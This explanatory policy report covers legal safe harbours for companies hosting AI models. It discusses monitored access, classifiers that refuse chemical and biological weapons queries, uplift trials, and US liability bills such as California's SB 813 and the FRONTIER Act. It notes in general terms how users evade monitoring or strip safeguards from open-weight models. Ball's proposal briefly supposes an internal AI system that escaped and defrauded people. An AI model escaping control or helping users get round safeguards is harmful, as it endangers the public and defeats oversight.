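# Safe-harbour certification for hosted AI models: monitored access, refusal of weapons queries, and how to check them

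## Background: hosted models, weapons queries and the idea of a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a party from some or all legal liability if it meets stated conditions. Safe-harbour certification would apply this idea to companies that run AI models for the public. An approved outside body would examine a company's defences against misuse, and a company that passed would have some protection in court if a user later did harm with the model's help. Two conditions matter most when the feared harm is a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. The company must know something about its users and watch what they do (monitored access), and the model must refuse requests that would help someone make such a weapon. As of December 2026, no government appears to issue a certificate with exactly these conditions, though parts of one exist in bills, some legislation and the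 voluntary practices of the larger AI companies.

### What the provider of a hosted model can see

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and its parameters, the billions of numbers produced by training, stay there. People use the model through an app or a website, while other companies' software uses it through an API (application programming interface), a channel for sending requests and receiving answers. Every request and answer therefore passes through the provider's systems, usually linked to an account.

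A provider that hosts a model can intervene at several points. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it can use a classifier (a separate model or probe that judges whether a request or an answer is dangerous) to cut off an exchange. It can also keep records, look for patterns in weeks of an account's traffic, and close the account. Finally, it can set different restrictions for different users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are one model with identical parameters. Anyone may use Fable, which has extra blocks on risky biology and cybersecurity work, while Mythos has looser blocks and is open only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

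A host can also alter its safeguards after release. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards on an earlier model, Fable 5. These safeguards pass flagged questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut these hand-overs by about 85% in the company's tests. The next month, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), the company disclosed that it had blocked five cases of worrying biological research by scientists using Claude. Gounder complains that no law required Anthropic to do this.

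The host sees only text and files, not what a user does afterwards in a garage or laboratory. A user can also evade monitoring by giving a false identity, or by spreading questions across several companies' models so that each company sees only part of the plan.

A developer has none of these powers over copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Reflection AI released one such model, Beam, in November 2026. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), but anyone who has the parameters can change them and so change that behaviour. In the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment with expert advisers from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and that attackers can run the models offline,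 where nobody can oversee their use. The developer then has no log to inspect and no account to suspend. A company that hosts Beam could still monitor its own customers, but a certificate for that service would not cover any other copy.

### Weapons queries and uplift

CBRN weapons are chemical (poisons such as nerve agents), biological (pathogens and toxins), radiological (devices that scatter radioactive material) or nuclear. A CBRN query is a request whose answer could help someone make or use one of these weapons. Few such queries look suspicious, because vaccine researchers and pesticide chemists ask many of the same questions.

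Risk depends on uplift, which is how much using the model, rather than other sources, increases a person's chance of causing harm. A model that repeats what a quick web search would find provides almost none. Researchers estimate uplift by giving one group the model and the internet and another group the internet alone, then dividing the first group's success rate by the second's. The tasks are usually harmless stand-ins because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, a realistic trial might breach national-security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.

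The most demanding public trial took place in a working laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models greatly reducing the completion rate or more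 than doubling it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later statistical model, they estimated a 1.4-fold gain for a typical task, again with a range (0.74 to 2.62) that includes no effect. The clearest difference was in partial progress, where the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

Results are very different for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight collections relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet only (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four collections that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. Models working alone often did better still, which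 suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could. Despite the safeguards at the time, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information.

A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), takes the two results together as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't learn from text. Two articles from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio give reasons to doubt this explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts of the 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Models from 2026 advise more accurately. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*,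 argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the 2025 null result was partly due to the weakness of that year's models, and this limitation has been shrinking. Only a new laboratory trial could show how much of it remains.

In 2025 Anthropic tested how much Claude helps people plan to acquire a bioweapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan, some using a version of Claude without safeguards and others using basic internet resources. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which covers seven large developers, lists no other trial of this kind. Bengio and colleagues describe the help from such unsafeguarded models as substantial, and the effects in earlier studies as small or absent.

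In April 2026, Anthropic reported a harder test in the system card, or safety document, that it published with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, against 6.6 for the ten who used an older model, and did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. Nobody produced a protocol that would have worked. Anthropic had set the threshold for notable capability at an average of fewer than 1.8 failures.

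Since then the companies have relied mostly on written tests and expert opinion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 55.78% on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, where human virologists averaged 22.1%. Astra exceeded the company's warning thresholds on three of four such tests. It exceeded one of them only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, on the cautious assumption that the model knew what it declined to say. OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, and says that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

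Anthropic sorts the danger into two levels. A model at the lower level, CB-1, can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model at the upper level, CB-2, can replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to make a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Of three chemists, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a zero. Whether a model has reached CB-2 has become harder to judge. In June 2026, Anthropic called its decision on the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the version without safeguards could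 significantly help well-resourced attackers.

These are companies' verdicts on their own products. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and to conduct independent risk assessments. Bengio and colleagues note that chemical risks have been studied less than biological ones, and OpenAI uses its biological tests as the indicator for both. The public trials hardly cover radiological and nuclear weapons. Current models seem to give real help with knowledge and planning in biology. Their effect on finished laboratory work seems uncertain and is probably growing, so anyone who writes a certificate now will have to do so before that question is settled.

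### What a safe harbour is, and whom it shelters

The best-known safe harbour on the internet comes from US copyright law. When a user uploads a pirated film to a video site, the site may owe damages for hosting it. Under section 512 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, the site escapes those damages if it meets certain conditions. Among other things, it must not have known of the infringement, must take the film down promptly when the owner gives notice, and must adopt and enforce a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

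A site that fails a condition loses its protection, but the copyright owner still has to prove the case. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that the internet provider Cox had forfeited its safe harbour because it barely enforced its written policy on repeat infringers. But the court also threw out the $25 million verdict against Cox, because the trial judge had misdirected the jury on the underlying claim. The copyright rule is a poor model for AI in one respect, because section 512 does not make protection depend on monitoring users, but an AI safe harbour that required monitored access would.

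In AI policy, "safe harbour" has two meanings, and people in the field use both without saying which they mean. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency (NTIA), notes that the protected party may be "an AI actor or an independent researcher". A safe harbour for researchers protects people who test a company's model for faults from being sued or losing their accounts. A safe harbour for developers protects a company that meets a standard if harm still follows. Certification of hosted models is the second kind, as was California's SB 813 when it was introduced in 2025. In NTIA's public consultation, a number of commenters wanted protection for researchers, while some of the few who discussed protection for AI companies doubted that it was appropriate. One of the doubters, The Future Society, warned of "liability-washing", in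 which companies pay for outside audits to escape blame.

Certification is an outside body's formal statement that a company or product meets set criteria. Accreditation is official approval of the body that does the certifying. An audit compares records and practice with the criteria, and may end in a report without a certificate. A licence is government permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. A company could still trade without a voluntary safe-harbour certificate, but at its own legal risk.

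### Liability without a safe harbour

Nobody can say with confidence how large that risk is. NTIA left courts, agencies and legislatures to work out AI liability. No settled case law covers a chatbot that helped a poisoner, so a victim's lawyer in the United States would have to start from general tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which differs somewhat from state to state.

Negligence is the obvious claim. The victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and thereby caused the injury. The company would answer that the user's crime was the true cause. Courts often accept that argument, but less readily when a careful defendant should have guarded against that kind of crime, and a plaintiff could cite the company's own system card as evidence that it should have. Causation also depends on uplift, because the model may have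 made no difference if the attacker could have found the same instructions in a library. NTIA notes that, in practice, people harmed by AI systems often lack the information to prove how the harm came about.

Complying with a standard helps a defendant in a negligence case but is not conclusive. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held the owners of two tugs liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though few tugs did at the time. By the same reasoning, a certificate with no statute behind it would be evidence of care that a jury could reject. A safe-harbour law would change how much weight that evidence carries.

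Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. A plaintiff may argue that the design was defective because a safer one was feasible at reasonable cost, and might point to a stricter classifier on a rival's model. A court would first have to decide whether software that produces text is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a teenage user's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, so far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The ruling came from a single trial court at an early stage of the case.

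The usual claim for states and cities is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public holds in common. Governments have used it against opioid makers with mixed results. Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, refusing to extend the doctrine to the sale of a lawful product. A government suing over an AI-assisted attack would face the same objection.

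Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute passed in 1996, might bar many of these claims. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider", so a forum is generally not liable for its members' posts. The protection fits a chatbot's answers poorly, because the model composes the text and the Act counts anyone even partly responsible for creating information as a content provider. A company might reply that the user's prompt and other people's writings are the real source. During argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that generated text might fall outside the protection, and two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does fall outside. The Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on that question. If Section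 230 did cover generated text, companies would already have most of what a certificate could offer them.

### An imagined case

Suppose a state passes a safe-harbour law, and a fictional company called Larkspur hosts a model that is strong in biology and chemistry. The law defines the protection, and a state agency approves the certification criteria and accredits three certifiers. Larkspur applies to one of the certifiers and pays its fee.

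The certifier first examines access to the model, checking how Larkspur identifies customers, what traffic it records and for how long, and who reads alerts overnight. Its testers then send the model a confidential set of dangerous requests and a set of legitimate ones, because a model that refused every chemistry question would pass a test that used only dangerous requests. Specialists spend some weeks trying to break the safeguards, and auditors visit the company to check that the system under test is the one customers use. Larkspur fails on one point, fixes it, and receives a certificate that names the model and its safeguards and expires after a year.

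Seven months later, Larkspur loosens a classifier that has been annoying paying customers. Two months after that, a patient man using a false identity gets the model to help him make a toxic gas, and he injures forty people with it in a railway station. The victims sue for negligence and defective design. Larkspur produces its certificate. The victims' lawyers reply that the certified system no longer existed on the day of the attack, and they ask the court for the company's change log.

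## What legal protection the certificate gives

The victims could use Larkspur's change log to show that the company had abandoned the system its certifier approved. Whether that wins their case depends on the kind of protection the imagined statute grants. Legislatures can choose among several kinds, which require an injured person to prove very different things.

### From evidence of care to immunity

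Under the weakest protection, the certificate counts as evidence of reasonable care, much as it would in court without any statute. The victims must still prove every element of negligence, but they need only show that each is more likely true than not. If Larkspur shows the jury its certificate, the victims can answer that the criteria were lax, that Larkspur misled the certifier, or that the classifier in use on the day was not the one the certifier had tested.

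Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that a certified company took reasonable care until the other side shows otherwise. Victims in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness, so a presumption that any credible contrary evidence can remove gives the company little extra protection. A legislature can make the presumption much stronger by requiring "clear and convincing" proof of carelessness, or by letting only certain facts defeat it, such as proof that the company defrauded the certifier. A presumption of care may also be useless against a product liability claim, where care is often not the issue.

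A company that relies on an affirmative defence must raise and prove it. Larkspur would have to show that it held a valid certificate for this model at the relevant time. If it did, the claim would fail even if the victims could prove carelessness. The statute might make exceptions, typically for intentional harm and sometimes for recklessness (consciously ignoring a serious risk). Since 2018 Ohio has offered businesses such a defence against claims over data breaches, if they keep a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised standard. Larkspur's lawyers and the victims' lawyers would argue over whether the certificate still covered the model after the company loosened the classifier.

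A cap limits the damages a company pays but doesn't change how fault is decided. Victims must still prove their whole case, and if they win, they share no more than a set sum. Congress capped the liability of nuclear operators in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and the industry now funds compensation up to the limit through insurance and a common pool. How much a cap protects a company depends on its size. A high cap would not reduce compensation for forty people injured in a station, but a low cap would leave each victim of a mass-casualty attack with almost nothing.

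Immunity ends the claim, usually before the victims can demand the company's documents. The PREP Act of 2005 gives immunity to makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. To meet that exception, a plaintiff must show that the company acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. Under similar immunity, Larkspur's victims would have to prove the same things, perhaps without seeing the change log.

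A company that lied to its certifier, or stopped complying after it passed, should lose these protections. But a court may not take them away unless the statute provides for it.

### Ball's bargain

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes how a legislature could offer AI developers legal protection in exchange for certification. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Joining would be voluntary. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort over harm caused by other people's misuse of its model.

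Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) would cancel the protection, but ordinary carelessness would not. The private certifier could also withdraw the protection for non-compliance. If the commission revoked the certifier's own licence, every developer it had certified would lose protection at once. Ball means this to discourage companies from choosing the most lenient certifier. If Larkspur had loosened its classifier through ordinary carelessness, the victims' best hope would be that the certifier withdrew the certificate, and then only if the withdrawal was backdated to the day of the attack.

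The protection covers only tort claims. Developers could still be liable under civil rights and consumer protection statutes, and for harm from their own use of a model, such as an internal system that escaped and defrauded people. Ball also suggests weaker versions of the protection. Full protection might apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage or some number of deaths. Above it, developers would have either a rebuttable presumption in their favour or no protection. Alternatively, the presumption might apply to all claims, in which case Ball expects some companies not to join the scheme.

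Ball took much of the idea from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, which compete to find the best way to achieve them. AI companies must have a regulator and pay for its services, but they may switch between regulators. Ball's version is voluntary, so it offers companies protection from lawsuits as a reason to join.

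Ball argues against leaving misuse to the courts by comparing AI to telephones and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and nobody would think of suing a power company because a criminal used electricity. Intelligence has even more uses than electricity, Ball argues, so a court could call almost any harm foreseeable. Plaintiffs would also sue whoever had the most money. In Ball's example, if Manus, a Chinese AI agent built partly on an Anthropic model, had injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, whatever its share of the blame. Most tort cases end in settlement or dismissal and so give other companies little guidance. Only about half the money awarded reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal vaccine compensation programme.

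The telephone analogy fits hosted models badly. A host's model writes every answer and the host can screen every request, whereas a telephone company does not compose its customers' calls. Ball's own list of safeguards that only a developer can take charge of includes monitoring for illicit requests. Ball also acknowledges that telephone and power companies are heavily regulated, and AI has no equivalent regulation for a voluntary certificate to supplement. The complaint about waste and unpredictability is stronger, but Ball's outline includes no fund for victims of misuse, whereas the vaccine programme pays the people it stops from suing.

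### How California's bill lost its shield

Ball was then a fellow of Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813 and hoped to become one of its certifiers. Under the March 2025 version of the bill, the state's attorney general would designate private certifiers, whose plans would have to address CBRN threats, among other dangers. A defendant sued over personal injury or property damage could raise as an affirmative defence that the model or application was certified at the time of the injury. The law firm Pillsbury described this to its clients as a "certification shield".

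The protection was much broader than Ball's. A company would lose it only for intentional misconduct, not for recklessness, and it covered more than misuse by others. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the staff analysis for the April hearing, described it as near total immunity for both developers and businesses that deployed certified products. The analysis gave the example of a fleet operator that notices serious faults in its certified self-driving software and sends the cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the operator nor the developer.

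The staff's main objection was that the shield would weaken a company's incentive to keep looking for dangers after its product is on sale, because it would have less fear of a lawsuit. The company would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required, and a business that deployed the product would be better off not looking for dangers, since it could then never appear to have intended the harm. Certifiers competing for customers might also lower their standards. A coalition of consumer and children's groups objected that a developer would still have its defence while the certifier was withdrawing the certificate. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, argued that the shield was unnecessary because a company that met a good standard could already tell the court so.

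Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The presumption protected only developers, and a plaintiff could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. A plaintiff already needs such evidence to win a negligence case, so the amendment removed most of the protection. The committee then approved the bill by ten votes to none.

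By January 2026 the bill no longer contained even the presumption. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that it was removed when a new state commission replaced the attorney general as the body that would designate certifiers. The industry group TechNet still objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). In one sense TechNet was right, because the bill now offered companies nothing definite in return for volunteering.

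The sentence on liability that is now law first appeared in July 2026, among the amendments listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. Under section 8898.4 of the final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), when a plaintiff claims that AI caused harm, the fact that the system was audited to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Only the weakest protection survived, which is that the audit can count as evidence of care, with no presumption, defence, cap or immunity.

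Even that evidence could work against a company. The sentence refers to an audit having taken place, not to the company having passed it, so a plaintiff could presumably use a bad audit as readily as a defendant could use a good one. The same section also provides that failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable, which helps companies that never volunteer. The sentence also has little practical use yet. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, but the state agency in charge has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for certifiers. The audits defined in the law cover the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and those controls may or may not include its defences against weapons queries.

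According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported the final bill although it contained no legal shield, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed it for adding California-only rules before national and international standards had settled.

### The federal bill and two Illinois bills

Under the proposal in Congress, only the certifier would gain immunity. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would require the largest AI developers to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) and obtain a report from it at least every six months. If a catastrophe followed, nobody could sue the IVO except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The bill uses the PREP Act's definition of wilful misconduct and requires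 clear and convincing proof. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct, and any IVO that was sued could ask for dismissal before handing over documents.

The bill as introduced has no such clause for developers. It would stop states from imposing new duties on them for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. It leaves in place general laws that do not single out AI developers, so ordinary negligence and product liability law should still apply. A state could probably still offer a voluntary safe harbour, since an offer imposes no duty, though a court might disagree.

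Because the assessment is compulsory, Congress does not need to offer developers legal protection in exchange for their cooperation. The reports might even increase developers' legal risk. If an IVO warned a company about a weak safeguard and the company did not fix it, a victim's lawyer could use the warning as strong evidence against the company.

In 2026, Illinois considered a bill that was far more generous to developers. Under SB 3444, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) would not be liable for "critical harms" they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published their safety protocol and transparency reports. Critical harms meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill did not require an outside body to judge the protocol adequate.

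Under SB 3444, protection would begin once the harm is very large, whereas in Ball's softer version it weakens at that point. Under SB 3444, Larkspur's forty victims could have sued for ordinary carelessness, but if the same gas had injured a hundred people, none of them could have. It is hard to see a safety argument for this, but the financial argument is clear, because claims on that scale are the ones that could bankrupt a developer.

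Illinois instead adopted a different AI safety bill, SB 315. It requires large developers to pay for an annual independent audit, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

### Protection without a new immunity

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have argued that certification can protect developers without a special liability clause. If the federal government set standards and independent bodies certified developers against them, courts would have a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and a certified developer could point to it. Protection would then build up through the common law as judges decided cases. The Consumer Attorneys of California made much the same point against SB 813, and the law that California eventually passed relies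 on it.

Existing law partly supports such protection, because compliance with a standard already counts as evidence of care. Some states go further. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met mandatory federal safety standards, unless the plaintiff shows that the standards were inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the government. Meeting a voluntary standard would not trigger this presumption.

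This route also keeps the incentive to do more than the standard requires, because a jury can still find a certified company careless. But developers would not know how much protection a certificate gave until courts had decided several cases. That would take years, and as Ball notes, few tort cases reach a decision. Until then, the certificate would do little to help a company estimate its liability before releasing a model.

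### The SAFETY Act of 2002

Congress has already tied liability protection to an official product review in a related area. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies worried that a single failure of an airport scanner or security service could ruin them. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets them apply to the Department of Homeland Security for either of two levels of protection.

A company with the lower level, designation, must carry an amount of liability insurance that the department sets. Its liability for an act of terrorism is capped at that amount, and it owes no punitive damages. Certification, the higher level, requires the department to find that the technology works as intended and is safe. A certified company is presumed to be entitled to the government contractor defence, which normally shields firms that build equipment to the government's own specifications. Only fraud or wilful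 misconduct in the company's application can overcome that presumption, so a plaintiff who proves that the technology was badly designed still loses.

Two features would be useful in an AI scheme. The insurance requirement lets victims collect some compensation, and a company can lose its designation if it makes the technology significantly less safe or effective. Larkspur's loosening of its classifier could well be such a change.

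One weakness of the Act is that its protection applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an act of terrorism took place. After a gunman fired on a Las Vegas concert from a hotel window in 2017, the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, claimed protection because the concert's security contractor held a certification. The secretary had made no such determination. MGM settled with the victims for about $800 million, and no court decided whether its claim was sound. An AI statute that protected companies only from "misuse" or "catastrophic" harm would invite similar disputes over what those terms cover.

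The comparison is also imperfect because a hosted model might help to carry out an attack, whereas a scanner that fails has only failed to stop one. This difference favours caution about repeating the trade Congress made when it gave up some of the victims' rights to get more scanners into airports.

### What protection does to the incentive to take care

An example with invented figures illustrates the Senate staff's objection about incentives. Suppose a developer has $20 billion of assets, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that does $100 billion of harm. A new safeguard would halve that risk and cost $8 million a year.

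The safeguard is well worth its cost to society, since it prevents an expected $50 million of harm a year (half of 1 in 1,000, times $100 billion). The developer benefits less because it can't pay out more than the $20 billion it owns. If victims would always win without legal protection, the developer's expected liability is $20 million a year (1 in 1,000 times $20 billion), and the safeguard cuts it to $10 million.

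| Legal position | Expected yearly liability without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Presumption that victims rebut a quarter of the time | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Immunity | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A developer that cared only about money would buy the safeguard if it had no legal protection, because the $10 million saved in expected damages would exceed the $8 million price. It would not buy the safeguard if it had the presumption or immunity. With the presumption, the purchase would pay for itself only if victims rebutted the presumption at least 80% of the time. A $5 billion cap on damages would have the same effect as the presumption, and the cap would have to be at least $16 billion for the purchase to pay for itself.

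If the certificate gives strong protection, liability no longer gives the developer a reason to add safeguards that the criteria leave out. The criteria therefore have to require any safeguard that is needed, either by name or through a test that a developer cannot pass without it. This matters a good deal for weapons queries, because people keep finding new ways around the safeguards and a list written in January may be out of date by June.

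The same figures suggest how much a certifier could ask for. Outside the scheme, the developer's cheapest option is to buy the safeguard and bear the remaining risk, at a total cost of $18 million a year. It would therefore agree to any set of safeguards costing less than that in return for immunity. A certifier that required only the $8 million safeguard would be asking for far too little. But no voluntary scheme could get this developer to spend $30 million, even on a safeguard that saved society $50 million. A government would have to compel that spending, as in the FRONTIER Act.

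Defenders of a safe harbour can reply that the example overstates how reliably the courts would hold developers liable. Victims would not always win, because causation would be hard to prove. If they won only half the time, the safeguard would save an unprotected developer $5 million, so the developer would not spend the $8 million it costs. But it would still join a scheme that offered immunity in exchange for the safeguard, because $8 million is less than the $10 million of liability it would otherwise expect. Certification would then produce a safeguard that the threat of lawsuits had not. However, a developer that fears the courts less will also pay less for protection from them, which limits what a certifier can demand.

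The other argument for the scheme is legal certainty. Ball argues that if nothing changes, judges and juries without technical knowledge will write the first real safety standards for AI, in whatever order accidents bring them cases, and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. A certificate lets a developer know in advance what it has to do. Because the scheme is voluntary, a company that thinks ordinary tort law is less burdensome can stay under it, and Ball regards that choice as a useful test of the two systems.

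The developer makes that choice, but the people on the station platform never agreed to give up their claims. In the invented example, they and other victims could recover $20 billion of their $100 billion loss if the developer had no protection, and nothing if it had immunity, however good its safeguards were. A statute could narrow that gap by borrowing the SAFETY Act's insurance requirement. A certified company would then know the most it could owe, and its victims would have someone to collect from.

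## Who writes the criteria and who certifies

The more legal protection a certificate gives, the more it matters who wrote its criteria and who decided that a company met them. In the imagined case, a state agency approved the criteria, and Larkspur chose and paid its certifier. Real laws and proposals divide these jobs differently. Few mention monitored access or the refusal of CBRN queries, and most leave both to the certifier or to standards that nobody has written yet.

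### California's verification organisations, registry and roadmap

SB 813 has California's Government Operations Agency designate the state's IVOs. To be designated, an auditor must send the agency its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency then applies its own criteria, but according to the final text on GovBuddy, it must at least consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses.

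An IVO in California will therefore largely design its own test. An earlier draft gave more of that work to a new state commission. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, the commission would have published minimum standards for complying with California law and advanced standards for systems that went substantially further. Legislators dropped the commission, and the final law directs the agency to look at existing standards and convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law does not mention monitored access or CBRN refusal, and it omits the 2025 draft's requirement to plan for CBRN threats.

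Developers don't have to hire an IVO. Those that do pay the IVO themselves, and it may charge reasonable market rates but may not accept payment terms that depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must take into account conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, failure to follow standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The list doesn't include approving a system that turns out to be unsafe, which is the plainest sign of a lax certifier. The agency could probably treat such a failure as evidence of incompetence, but the law doesn't require it to.

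A companion law, AB 1405, covers the wider group of AI auditors from which IVOs will come. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law must first join a public register. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not assess its own earlier work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. It must keep its evidence for ten years and state in each report what it could not examine. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the audited company for a year after the audit. The final law forbids job talks only while the person is working on the audit, so an auditor can apply for a job at the company soon after signing a favourable report.

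Registration involves no test of competence. An auditor supplies its contact details, a description of at most 500 words and its operating procedure, and the agency must publish a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. The agency can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to correct the violation. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following those of their own profession, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The agency put the cost of the 2025 version at $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the system.

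Governor Newsom began to press for stronger measures within weeks of signing the two laws. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites several apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons. It told agencies to speed up work on both laws and convened experts to recommend changes. The resulting roadmap came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends baseline state standards for all AI companies, and independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. One of its four expert advisers was Gillian Hadfield, co-author of *Regulatory Markets*. The roadmap is closer to her scheme than SB 813 is, since verification would be compulsory and the government would decide what it must achieve.

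The roadmap is not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a non-profit that works on frontier AI audits, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Monitored access and CBRN refusal do not appear in the headline recommendations, so their inclusion would depend on how the state writes its baseline.

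*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the way California implements its 2025 law on frontier AI will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. Other states may copy what it decides. Virginia is at an earlier stage, and its legislature has ordered a study of how to license IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.

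### Federal licences under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government much more control over certifiers than California has taken. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, it sorts developers by size. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it. Only very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would need an IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough. A smaller company would not need that judgment, even if its model were equally dangerous.

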